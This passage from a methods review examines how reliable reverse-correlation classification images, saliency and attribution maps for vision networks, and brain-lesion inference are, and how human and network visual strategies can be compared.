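where MAD is the median distance of the simulated lengths from their own median. The factor 1.4826 turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation, so infoVal works like a z-score.

The published results came from a different calculation. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that the computer code left out the 1.4826 and added up absolute values instead of squares. The second slip hardly mattered, but the first made every score about 1.48 times too large. They reran the main simulation, in which participants completed 1,000 trials and answered some of them at random:

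| Answers given at random | Above 1.96, as published | Above 1.96, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 62.5% | 97% | 88% |
| 75% | 55% | 30% |
| 100% (false positives) | 4.1% | 0.6% |

Brinkman and colleagues compared their false-positive rate of 4.8 per cent with a target of 5 per cent. But only scores above 1.96 count as signal, and an ordinary z-score exceeds 1.96 by chance in 2.5 per cent of cases, so the agreement was partly luck. The corrected score is stricter than necessary. A researcher can avoid the problem by counting how many of the 10,000 random participants had a longer average than the real participant, which gives a *p*-value without assuming a particular distribution.

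Brinkman and colleagues also tested real people, 62 in a laboratory and 89 online, who each chose the more male or more female face 1,000 times. On the inflated scores, 68 per cent of the laboratory participants and 54 per cent of the online ones passed 1.96, so the correct shares must be lower. Many people therefore produced an image indistinguishable from one produced by random choice, even after 1,000 trials on a distinction as familiar as gender. The recommended minimum of 500 trials rests on the same scores and is probably too low. The score's correlations with other signs of quality should still hold, because dividing every score by the same number does not change a correlation. Participants with higher scores produced more similar images when they repeated the task days later (*R*² = 0.63), and other people found their images more recognisably male or female (*R*² = 0.36).

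More trials help only while the participant is paying attention. If someone answers properly for 150 trials and then presses keys at random, the signal is weaker after 500 trials than after 300, because the extra answers add only noise. By the measure infoVal uses, it is about 40 per cent weaker.

A high infoVal shows that a participant's choices were consistent, but not what guided them. The simulated participants in Brinkman and colleagues' study knew nothing about faces and picked the brighter pattern, yet they scored well. A high score also doesn't make each visible feature trustworthy. For example, the even template over 4,096 pixels needs 320,000 trials to put every pixel five standard errors above zero. A test of the map's total length would detect that template half the time after about 560 trials, when the expected signal at each pixel is only a fifth of a standard error. If the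 test detects it at that stage, the researcher knows that the map contains some signal, but most of its bright and dark spots are still due to chance. A low score is ambiguous too, because the participant may have been careless or may have had no clear picture in mind.

### When new raters judge the images

In many of these studies, one group of people produces the images and a second group rates them. Dotsch and colleagues, for instance, had Dutch participants with low, moderate or high prejudice produce images of a "Moroccan" face. They averaged each group's images and asked other people how criminal and trustworthy each average looked. The more prejudiced groups' images received more negative ratings.

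Cone and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*, identified a flaw in the usual analysis of such designs. Even if a hundred people rate the images, there is only one image per group. Two groups of producers with identical ideas would make slightly different average images because they contain different people. The raters can all see that accidental difference, and the statistical test treats their agreement as evidence that the groups' ideas differ.

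Suppose that an average image's true rating varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and that each rater's score for it varies around that value with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the two groups really have the same ideas, an ordinary test at 0.05 finds a "significant" difference this often:

| Raters per image | False positives |
|---|---|
| 25 | 17% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 400 | 63% |

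Recruiting more raters normally makes a study more reliable, but here it makes the problem worse. The remedy is to have people rate each producer's own image and to use an analysis that allows for chance differences among both producers and raters. *Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt, 2024) cites an estimate by Cone and colleagues that the problem may affect about 66 per cent of past research. The estimate counts studies at risk, whose findings may still be true, and Schmitz and colleagues knew of no reports of failed replications.

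Few studies besides Dotsch and colleagues' have analysed individual images, because one person's image is much noisier than an average across people. Schmitz and colleagues tried to reduce this noise by letting participants choose from 12 or 20 noisy faces at a time instead of two, so that at least one was more likely to resemble what they had in mind. American participants picked the most Chinese-looking face. Judges rated the resulting images as highly as those from the usual method in one experiment, and more highly in another.

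### How the base face shows through

Raters see the base face as well as the noise, so even a participant who chose at random produces a recognisable face. The average of 1,000 random patterns has about 3 per cent of the contrast of a single one, and would be almost invisible. But the usual software stretches the average's contrast until its range of brightness matches the base face's. Random blotches near the mouth can then look like a slight smile, and a rater will easily judge how friendly the face is.

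Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch (2017), in *Visualising mental representations*, describe two ways to scale the images. Scaling each image separately brings out the most detail, but amplifies noise most in the images with the least signal. Scaling all the images by the same factor leaves those with little signal close to the plain base face, which is less misleading when the strength of the signal matters.

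The base face also limits what an experiment can find. If its mouth is closed, participants can hardly produce an open one, and the method has recovered a specific person's face only when the base already resembled that person. Researchers accept these limits because a base face greatly reduces the number of trials needed. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* puts the reduction at about tenfold, from thousands to several hundred. To check how much the base contributes, researchers can display the averaged noise without it and have raters judge images from simulated random choices along with the real ones. If raters also find the random images trustworthy, that impression came from the base face.

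### Testing a map of a network

An experimenter can shuffle a network's scores among the masks, as with a person's responses, without running the network again. The experimenter can also make a second map from new masks and correlate it with the first. With 4,000 masks, half the picture visible and scores that have a standard deviation of 0.3, each region's importance has a standard error of about 0.01. Two such maps will correlate at about 0.5 if the true importances have a standard deviation of 0.01 across regions, and at above 0.95 if that standard deviation is 0.05. A sliding square always gives the same map for the same picture, so the experimenter should instead shift the grid of positions or change the size of the square.

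These tests rule out sampling error, but a map from an untrained network passes them too. The network's weights are random but fixed, so it responds to each mask the same way every time and produces a repeatable map. The experimenter therefore also has to test whether a network's map depends on anything the network learned.

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network, stayed much the same until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. These maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines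 in any photograph without any training. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and checked whether its maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Methods that multiply the weights by the image have the same problem as a base face. If a linear network with random weights is given a white digit on a background of zeros, the product of weight and pixel is zero everywhere in the background, so the map has the shape of the digit whatever the weights are. An occlusion map also has the digit's shape if the fill matches the background. A reader might conclude from such a map that the network had learned to ignore everything but the digit.

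Passing the randomisation test is a low bar, since a method that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass. A planted feature is a more demanding test because the experimenter knows the right answer. Borji and Lin's small x in the corner of the zeros is an example. The procedure has three parts that are easy to neglect:

- The experimenter has to confirm that the network uses the cue, by adding it to new pictures and removing it from others. If the answers don't change, a map that leaves the cue out is correct.
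- A second network, trained with the cue on random pictures so that it predicts nothing, shows whether the method marks any conspicuous object. A good method marks the cue only for the first network.
- The score needs a chance level. A 3 by 3 mark covers 9 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, so the peak of a random map would fall on it about once in 87 attempts.

A method that finds a small, bright mark may still miss a faint texture or a cue spread over the whole picture, so the planted cue should resemble the kind the experimenter is worried about.

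Recent work includes some good controls. For example, Lin and colleagues scaled down random directions for comparison in their 2026 study of DINOv3. Stability is not enough, though. Muzellec and colleagues' 2025 comparison of mapping methods suggests that several methods can each give a stable map and still disagree.

*Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces* examined 12 studies for problems such as order effects and careless answering, and it describes tests of the reliability and validity of classification images as rare. Papers that present occlusion or random-mask maps seldom seem to report a permutation test or a second set of masks, though neither takes much computation. The omission matters most when researchers use one map as the standard for judging others, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* does with RISE. If two RISE maps of the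 same picture correlate at 0.5, even a perfect map would correlate with either of them at only about 0.7.

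## Comparing the regions used by people and by networks

Suppose a map of the regions a person uses in some photographs correlates at 0.4 with a map of the regions a network uses. The person and the network may use different regions, but the correlation could also be low because the person had only a tenth of a second to look, because the task was harder for one of them, or because the person's map is too noisy to correlate at more than 0.4 with any other map.

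### Conditions for a fair comparison

Ideally, the person and the network get the same images, masks and possible answers. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) advise researchers to state and allow for any differences they can't remove. Exposure time is one such difference. Experimenters often show people a picture for 100 or 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for eye movements. An ordinary network processes every picture in a fixed number of steps, so no exposure time for people is exactly equivalent.

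Giving a person and a network the same images can make the task harder for one than for the other. If a person needs 20 holes in a Bubbles mask to be right 75 per cent of the time and a network needs 60, matching their accuracy means showing them different images. Networks are quick to test, so the experimenter can make both comparisons, one with the person's masks and one with masks adjusted for the network. A difference in the regions used that appears in both comparisons is unlikely to come only from the difficulty or only from the number of holes.

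Noise limits how closely any two sets of results can agree. To estimate the limit, the experimenter splits one observer's trials at random into halves, computes a result from each half and correlates the two. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full set is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which is higher because the full set has twice as many trials. The noise ceiling for comparing observers A and B is

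√(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If the two halves of a person's data correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the full data is 0.67. A network that always gives the same answer to the same image has a reliability of 1, so its highest expected correlation with this person is 0.82. A correlation of 0.6 is 73 per cent of that maximum.

The ceiling depends on how the experimenter splits the data. Comparing halves of one person's trials measures that person's consistency, while comparing halves of a group measures how stable the group's average is. Neither measures the agreement between two individuals. A good model can exceed that agreement because people differ, as the best models did in Daube and colleagues' study of face similarity.

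Two observers may also use the same regions because few other regions of the images contain useful information. If a person's map and a network's map each correlate at 0.6 with an ideal observer's, they should correlate at about 0.36 with each other even if they have nothing else in common. An experimenter can calculate the ideal observer for two known faces in noise, but not for ordinary photographs of, say, horses and cows, because nobody knows all the ways the two sets of photographs differ.

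A deliberately limited model can serve as a substitute. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, which people are thought to do by following the whole line. The network was right 99.95 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for people. But BagNet-33, a network that only adds up evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, came close to 90 per cent. A loose end on a short edge was often enough to identify an open outline, so the task did not require following the whole line.

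### Minimal recognisable images

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (*Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, 2016) looked for the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can recognise. They cropped a picture or lowered its resolution step by step until more than half the participants failed to name the object. A minimal image is one that people recognise even though they fail to recognise any of its five slightly smaller or coarser versions. The method needs many people because anyone who has seen a larger piece already knows what the smaller one shows. More than 15,000 took part (Ullman, *Minimal Images Class*), and the researchers recruited thousands of them through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay (Weizmann USA, *Advancing Technology*).

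Slightly reducing an image could make it much harder for people to recognise. In one pair of images, recognition fell from 88 to 14 per cent. The average drop was 71 percentage points for people, but only 14 for computer vision programs shown the same pairs. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the programs lacked.

Funke and colleagues objected that the search had selected images at the point where people begin to fail. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 to 20 per cent over a small reduction in image size, at around 20 pixels for a person and 40 for a network. The network would fail on both images in a pair selected around 20 pixels, so it would show no drop. Selecting pairs around 40 pixels would reverse the result.

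When they ran the search on BagNet-33 instead, using the original photographs, the network's drop was 99 points. In one example, the probability it gave fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002. This removes the evidence that only people have sharp drops. It doesn't show that the drops are alike, because the human figure is a proportion of many people, who fail at slightly different sizes, while the network's figure is a single network's probability. People and networks also still need different pieces.

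In *A novel feature-scrambling approach*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) later searched for minimal images in networks trained on sketches. These networks gained little from combining information over areas larger than 47 by 47 pixels, which suggests that the features they need cover at most 4 to 5 per cent of the picture.

### Training a network to look where people look

If a network uses different regions from people, one response is to train it to use the same ones. In 2019 Linsley and colleagues described ClickMe, an online game in which players uncovered the parts of a photograph that they thought would help a computer partner recognise it. The researchers then trained networks to give more weight to those parts. In 2022 Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks with human data of this kind and found that the most accurate networks were becoming less like people in the regions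 they used. Their remedy was to minimise

classification error + *λ* × difference between the network's map and the human map,

where *λ* sets the importance of matching people. The networks trained this way agreed better with people and also classified more accurately.

The gain in accuracy suggests that the human maps contain useful information about the objects. The gain in agreement is weaker evidence of human-like processing, since the training rewarded it directly. A better test would use a measure that played no part in training, such as which masked pictures the network gets wrong. The ClickMe maps also show what players believed would help, so a player might uncover a dog's face even if the outline of its ears was enough.

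Daube and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using reverse correlation on both people and models. They related the generator's settings for a set of random faces to a participant's ratings and to the ratings each model predicted for that participant, then compared the features that mattered. This method can detect that two observers use the same region differently, for instance if one responds to a wider jaw and the other to a longer one.

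### Suppressing shape, texture and colour

Researchers can also compare the kinds of information that people and networks use, rather than the regions. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet more often classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased toward texture.

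Later work found that the test had not treated the two cues, or people and networks, equally. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. When convolutional networks could give any of ImageNet's 1,000 answers, they named the shape on 4 per cent of the images and the texture on 21 per cent. Restricting the answers raised these figures to 20 and 30 per cent. Among answers that matched either cue, the share naming the shape therefore rose from 16 to 40 per cent.

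Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, noted that the original participants had answered by clicking on outlines of the objects, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape. Instead of putting cues in conflict, they suppressed them. They suppressed shape by cutting a picture into a grid of square blocks and shuffling them, texture by smoothing surfaces while mostly preserving edges, and colour by making the picture grey. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and chose from 16 written names. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Twelve networks classified the same 800 pictures.

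The table gives accuracy on the damaged pictures as a percentage of the same observer's accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 blocks | Shuffled, 6 by 6 blocks | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
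| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling small blocks of the image impaired every observer's performance the most. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this reliance.

The table supports comparisons between observers better than comparisons between features. Within a column, all observers faced the same damage, so the results clearly show that people cope with shuffled blocks far better than the basic ResNet-50 does, and that training alone can close much of the gap. Within a row, a larger drop may only mean that one kind of damage was more severe. The basic network lost more from smoothing than from shuffling large blocks, so even the ranking of shape and texture depends on block size. Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges,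 and ResNet-50's "crossword" answers to blacked-out patches show how strongly a network can react to such edges. The choice of pictures favoured the networks, because most were ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns and colours, and calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

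1 − *J* for the damaged pictures ÷ *J* for the originals.

The study used blur to suppress texture and smooth warping to suppress shape. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

Matching the damage is probably not the whole reason for the reversal, since Jiang and colleagues had also changed both operations. Four of the five networks already lost more from blur at the example settings the researchers chose before any matching. Their index also has a weakness, because they fitted it to the same 800 pictures using up to 512 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a program can separate categories partly by chance features of those pictures, so the index may rise whenever a picture changes, even if the picture remains just as recognisable. Until researchers agree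 on a unit for both kinds of damage, the claim that a network relies more on shape than on texture has no definite meaning, though the differences between people and networks under the same damage remain.

### MAPS: testing people with a network's map

Muzellec and colleagues used about 36,000 trials to make Bubbles maps of 40 photographs, and about 10,000 more to test how well people recognised the pictures when only the highest-ranked regions were visible. In October 2025 they proposed MAPS (Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies), which needs fewer trials. It hides the parts of a photograph that a network's attribution map ranks as unimportant, then checks whether observers respond to what remains as they do to the whole photograph.

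Their participants saw a photograph and then a blank screen, for 100 milliseconds each, before choosing which of two objects had been in the photograph. The ten kinds of object included bears, cars and chairs. For each photograph, the researchers calculated the proportion of trials answered correctly, across all the wrong alternatives. They define consistency as the correlation between these proportions for masked and whole photographs.

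Consistency can differ even when average accuracy is the same. Two observers who each recognise eight of ten photographs are equally accurate, but their results correlate at 1 if they miss the same two and at −0.25 if they have no misses in common. When Muzellec and colleagues cut out each object and replaced its background with grey, people were still right 93 per cent of the time, but consistency was only 0.38. With pictures made from the Bubbles maps, accuracy was lower, at 83 per cent, but consistency was 0.56. The object alone was therefore enough for recognition, but removing the background changed which photographs were difficult. The reliability of every set of responses was above 0.8, so noise can't explain a consistency as low as 0.38.

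Shared errors do not prove a shared strategy. Two observers who use different features may both fail on a photograph because the object is small or dark. An ideal observer would show how much agreement to expect from such causes, but none exists for photographs like these.

MAPS masks a picture by ranking its pixels by their absolute values in the attribution map, keeping the highest-ranked ones, for example the top 5 per cent, and turning the rest grey. The result depends on the attribution method, so Muzellec and colleagues first tested 12 methods on 11 networks. They paired each network with the one whose results on whole photographs were most similar. For each method, they measured how similar the pair's maps were and how similarly the two networks responded to pictures masked with one network's maps. If both measures rank the methods in the same order, responses can be used in place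 of maps, which is necessary with people because nobody can compute an attribution map for a person.

The rankings agreed for most networks. The correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.70, the highest value over 12 levels of masking. Choosing the highest value inflates the result. With 12 methods to rank, the best of 12 independent random correlations would average about 0.5, although the masking levels are not independent. Maps can also be similar without being correct, because guided backpropagation can produce similar maps for any two networks by marking the edges in the photograph.

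The methods differed little in how similarly paired networks responded to the masked pictures. Scores ranged from 0.66 for deconvolution, the worst method, to 0.73 for the best, which averaged gradients over noisy copies of each picture, as in SmoothGrad.

### What the human and macaque tests found

For the human test, Muzellec and colleagues showed 56 people the 40 photographs from the Bubbles experiment, masked with maps from ConvNeXt, the network whose results were most like people's. With only 5 per cent of the pixels visible, people were right 84 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Across six levels of masking, they were more accurate than with the Bubbles pictures (*p* = 0.016). Consistency was also higher, but not significantly (*p* = 0.07, one-sided). The six pairs in each comparison came from the same 40 photographs, so they are not independent.

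The difference in accuracy may have more to do with the layout of the visible pixels than with which regions matter. A Bubbles map keeps smooth patches, whereas a gradient map can scatter the same number of pixels over the whole object and trace its outline. Song, Cha and Seo's network for recognising birds was far more accurate when the missing pixels were scattered than when they formed a single block of the same size. A mask with the same number of pixels, made by an edge detector or an untrained ConvNeXt, would have been a useful control. Like Gosselin and Schyns's partial faces, the test shows that the pixels are sufficient, but not that people normally rely on them.

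Muzellec and colleagues also tried replacing the people in the masked condition with ConvNeXt. They correlated its results on masked pictures with people's results on whole ones and found no significant difference from the Bubbles experiment (*p* = 0.68), though a test with six pairs could easily miss a real difference. They report that the best attribution method beat the worst in this comparison, with *t*(5) = 1.888 and *p* = 0.009, but that value of *t* corresponds to a *p* of about 0.06 one-sided or 0.12 two-sided.

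Two macaques did the same task, and the network closest to them was a ResNet-50 trained without labels. Its results on masked pictures matched the monkeys' results on whole pictures better when the masks came from the best method than from the worst (*p* = 0.019), and the correlation approached the 0.79 found between monkeys and people. The network's responses to pictures with the better masks also better predicted activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects (*p* = 0.017).

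Only the network saw the masked pictures in these comparisons. The network already resembled the monkeys, so any mask that leaves its responses largely unchanged will preserve the resemblance. The preserved resemblance is good evidence that the better method finds pixels that matter to the network, but the monkeys might use other pixels. Jiang and colleagues' brain comparison has the same limitation, because the people in the scanner saw only undamaged photographs. Showing the masked pictures to the monkeys would directly test whether they use the same pixels as the network.

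MAPS is therefore useful for generating hypotheses about which regions people use, and researchers can reject a map if people fail on the masked pictures. It can't yet replace a human experiment. It also doesn't show whether another network that predicts people's behavior equally well would mark different pixels.

### When good predictors disagree

Re Depaolini and Hasson tested that possibility with judgements of authenticity. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that twenty-five people had rated for how real they looked. They left six networks already trained on other tasks unchanged and trained a small additional network on each to predict the average rating. They repeated this training ten times with different random seeds and divisions of the images.

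The ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at 0.50, which gives a reliability of 0.67 and a noise ceiling of 0.82. The two best networks, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, correlated with the ratings at 0.62 and 0.63. That is about three-quarters of the ceiling, or about 80 per cent after allowing for differences between training runs. Because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, the best network explained only about 60 per cent of the variation that a perfect model could explain. The other four networks had correlations of 0.50 to 0.56.

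Much of this success came from predicting image quality, which correlated at 0.84 with authenticity in people's ratings. After the researchers controlled for quality, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity was 0.24 for Barlow Twins, 0.16 for DenseNet161 and almost zero for the two VGG networks. The VGG maps may therefore show where an image looks sharp or blurred. EfficientNetB3 did capture something specific to authenticity, although it predicted authenticity less well than the VGG networks.

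Maps from the same network were mostly stable across seeds. With Grad-CAM, the average correlation between runs was 0.99 for four of the networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. With LIME, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. But only the small addition to each network changed between runs, so training whole networks from scratch might have given less stable maps.

Maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly. Grad-CAM maps correlated moderately at best, and LIME maps correlated less. Maps made by covering squares of three sizes had correlations near zero, apart from 0.35 between the two VGG networks. The researchers used only one run of each network for this last method and did not measure its stability, so noise may explain some of the disagreement. Noise is unlikely to explain the low LIME correlations, because averages of ten maps that correlate with one another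 at 0.76 or more should be very reliable. However, LIME's linear models fit the networks only moderately well.

A network's map is weak evidence of which regions a person uses, even when the network predicts that person's ratings well. If two networks' maps are uncorrelated with each other, a person's map can correlate with both at up to 0.71. With six such maps, the limit for correlating with all six is 0.41, so at least some of them must be poor descriptions of what people use. Accuracy in predicting ratings doesn't show which ones. Repeating the training doesn't help either, because a network can end up using the same wrong region every time.

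Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained models raised the correlation with people to 0.73, which suggests that the networks had picked up partly different information. A map of this combined model may be a better starting point, but it would still show the regions a model uses, not necessarily the ones people use. Re Depaolini and Hasson argue that choosing between maps requires independent human data. They warn that such data may be hard to collect, since whatever makes an image look authentic may not be confined to one part of it.

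When the cue is local, the most informative images are those on which the networks' maps conflict, just as the most informative faces for Guo and colleagues were those on which the networks' predictions conflicted. If one network's map marks the hands in a picture and another's marks the background, the experimenter can alter each region in turn and ask new people to rate the results. If the ratings change only when the hands are altered, that is evidence against the second map, even if its network better predicted the original ratings.

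## Inferring function from brain damage

Noise and masks show which information a person uses to make a judgement. Neuropsychologists use the lesion method to find out which parts of the brain the judgement depends on.

### From a deficit to a double dissociation

If a patient can't recognise faces after a stroke in region A, something the stroke changed was necessary for recognising faces. To conclude that it was region A, a neuropsychologist has to assume that the patient could recognise faces before, that the stroke damaged nothing else that matters, and that the rest of the brain still works as it did. To apply the conclusion to other people, the neuropsychologist also has to assume that their brains are organised the same way.

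Even then, region A may be necessary for recognising faces without being specific to them. Neuropsychologists therefore add a second task, such as recognising objects. A patient who fails only at recognising faces shows a single dissociation, which rules out any problem that would affect both tasks equally.

When brain damage impairs one task but spares another, both tasks may still depend on a shared system that one strains more than the other. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but not run. Both activities need the knee, but running strains it more.

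Suppose two tasks depend on the same system. The easy task needs 50 per cent of it for a perfect score and the hard task needs 90 per cent. If less of the system remains than a task needs, accuracy on that task falls in proportion.

| Share of the system still working | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% |

The patient with 60 per cent left shows a clear single dissociation, even though no part of the system is specific to the hard task. However, no amount of damage to this system makes performance worse on the easy task than on the hard one. A second patient who does well on the hard task and badly on the easy one would therefore rule out this explanation, and the two patients together would form a double dissociation.

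Some double dissociations can still come from one shared system. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls these resource artefacts. Suppose one patient has 80 per cent of the system left and scores 90 per cent with faces and 70 per cent with objects, while another has 40 per cent left and scores 20 per cent with faces and 50 per cent with objects. The first does better with faces than with objects and the second does the reverse, but the first beats the second at both tasks and may simply have less damage. The evidence for separate systems is stronger if each patient beats the other at one task, because a single system can't produce that pattern as long as having more of it never makes performance worse.

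Bullinaria gives a well-known example from reading. Patient KT could read all regular words and invented words, but only 47 per cent of irregular ones. Patient WB could read 90 per cent of real words, but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers inferred that people have one system for stored words and another for spelling rules. However, a single neural network trained on regular and irregular words learns to read both, and damaging it produces errors like KT's. Bullinaria found no similar explanation for WB's pattern. Chater notes that WB's kind of disorder challenges some network models even as a single dissociation. He concludes that researchers have to judge each deficit against particular models, because double dissociation is not a reliable general way to discover the mind's structure.

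### Remote effects, second lesions and recovery

Damage in one place can disturb distant parts of the brain, an effect called diaschisis. This can happen even when the two places aren't directly connected, according to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022). Suppose region B recognises faces but stops working when it loses signals that depend on region A. After a stroke in A, the patient can't recognise faces, and a scan shows damage only in A. A researcher who relied on the scan would wrongly conclude that A recognises faces.

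A second lesion can also partly undo the effect of a first. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes an example called the Sprague effect. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and further damage to the opposite superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze, partly restores it. The usual explanation is that the two sides inhibit each other, so the first lesion leaves one side too strong and the second restores the balance.

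After the first lesion, a researcher would conclude that the visual cortex was necessary for the lost ability. The second lesion shows that the rest of the brain can support at least some of that ability without the visual cortex. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that a double dissociation does not prevent this mistake, because it still combines results from lesions made one at a time.

Recovery can hide a damaged region's role in a function if other regions take over that function before the patient is tested. It can also exaggerate a dissociation. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that had learned to read single words and then retrained it. Immediately after the damage, the network read rare, irregularly spelled words only slightly worse than the separate effects of word frequency and regularity would predict. Retraining turned this small difference into a strong dissociation. A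 patient's scores months after a stroke may therefore reflect relearning as well as the original damage. Testing earlier leaves less time for relearning, but remote effects are then often at their strongest.

### Strokes follow blood vessels

Researchers usually combine data from many patients to average out individual differences. In the standard method, they divide brain scans into small cubes called voxels, then test whether patients with damage in each voxel have a given deficit more often than other patients. This treats damage at each voxel as independent of damage elsewhere. But a stroke destroys the tissue that a blocked artery supplies, so some voxels are nearly always damaged together.

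Suppose damage to either half of area A causes a deficit, but damage to area B does not. Of 100 patients, 20 have strokes that destroy B and the front half of A, 20 have strokes that destroy B and the back half of A, and 60 have strokes elsewhere. All 40 patients with the deficit have damage to B, but only 20 have damage to any given voxel in A. The test therefore gives its strongest result in B. Adding more patients with the same kinds of stroke makes this misleading result more statistically significant.

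Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured this error using scans from 581 stroke patients. For each of 90,469 voxels, they labelled every patient with damage there as having an imaginary deficit, then ran the standard analysis to see where it placed the function. On average, the centre of the significant region was 15.7 millimetres from the true voxel, and the errors followed the branching of the arteries.

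Part of that distance comes from using the centre of the significant region as the estimated location. When a function depends on a single voxel, the significant region always includes that voxel. But Mah and colleagues also simulated functions that depended on whole Brodmann areas, the numbered divisions of the cortex. In these simulations, damage to at least 20 per cent of an area caused a deficit nine times out of ten. Even the most significant voxel was on average 15.2 millimetres from the area's centre. Some of this distance is not error, because a voxel can be far from the centre of a large area and still lie inside it.

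A simulation with two critical areas shows a serious error more clearly. Researchers had disagreed about which damage causes visuospatial neglect, in which a patient ignores one side of space. Some evidence pointed to Brodmann areas 39 and 44, in the parietal and frontal lobes, while another study pointed to the superior temporal gyrus. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit that followed damage to either area 39 or area 44, and the standard analysis located the critical damage mainly in the superior temporal gyrus. The conflicting result could therefore have come from the shape of strokes, though the simulation doesn't show which areas cause neglect in real patients.

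Mah and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict the deficit from all the voxels at once. It correctly identified 80 per cent of the simulated patients with the deficit and 97 per cent of those without, and gave the most weight to voxels in the two correct areas. Nachev (2014) stresses in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* that such multivariate methods are necessary even if a function depends on only one area, because the problem is the structure of the lesions. However, these methods need hundreds or thousands of patients, and no method can separate two places that strokes always damage together.

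*Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* found displacements of a similar size, but they were smaller when the simulated functions followed the territories of the arteries. According to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, testing each voxel separately is still the most popular technique.

### Four methods with a known answer

In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) used the same 581 patients for a broader comparison. They divided the brain into 41 Brodmann areas, chose one or two to be responsible for an imaginary function, and calculated each patient's score from the actual damage. They then tested whether four methods could recover those areas.

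Two of the methods consider one area at a time. Lesion symptom correlation relates the amount of damage in an area to patients' scores, while lesion symptom mapping compares the scores of patients with and without damage there. The other two are multivariate. Multi-area pattern prediction measures how much worse a program predicts the scores when it has no data about an area. Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis estimates each area's Shapley value, using a program to predict the scores for combinations of damage that no patient has.

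The table gives the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as responsible or not.

| Simulated function | Correlation | Symptom mapping | Pattern prediction | Shapley analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, deficit all or nothing | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| One area, graded deficit | 29 | 46 | 96 | 95 |
| Two areas, deficit only if both are damaged | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Two areas, score is their average intactness | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |
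| Two areas that inhibit each other, graded deficit | 23 | 45 | 79 | 94 |

In the last row, a patient's score is 2*xy*/(*x*² + *y*²), where *x* and *y* are the intact shares of the two areas. Destroying half of one area lowers the score from 1 to 0.8, and then destroying half of the other returns the score to 1, as in the Sprague effect.

In the simplest case, symptom mapping always found the responsible area but also wrongly marked about 21 of the other 40. Correcting for the total size of each patient's lesion raised its accuracy from 48 to 71 per cent but still left about 12 false areas. These errors occurred because the method treated every significant area as responsible. The imaginary deficit exactly matched the damage in the true area, so no other area could have fitted better. Choosing only the best-fitting area would help in this case, but not when a function depends on several areas.

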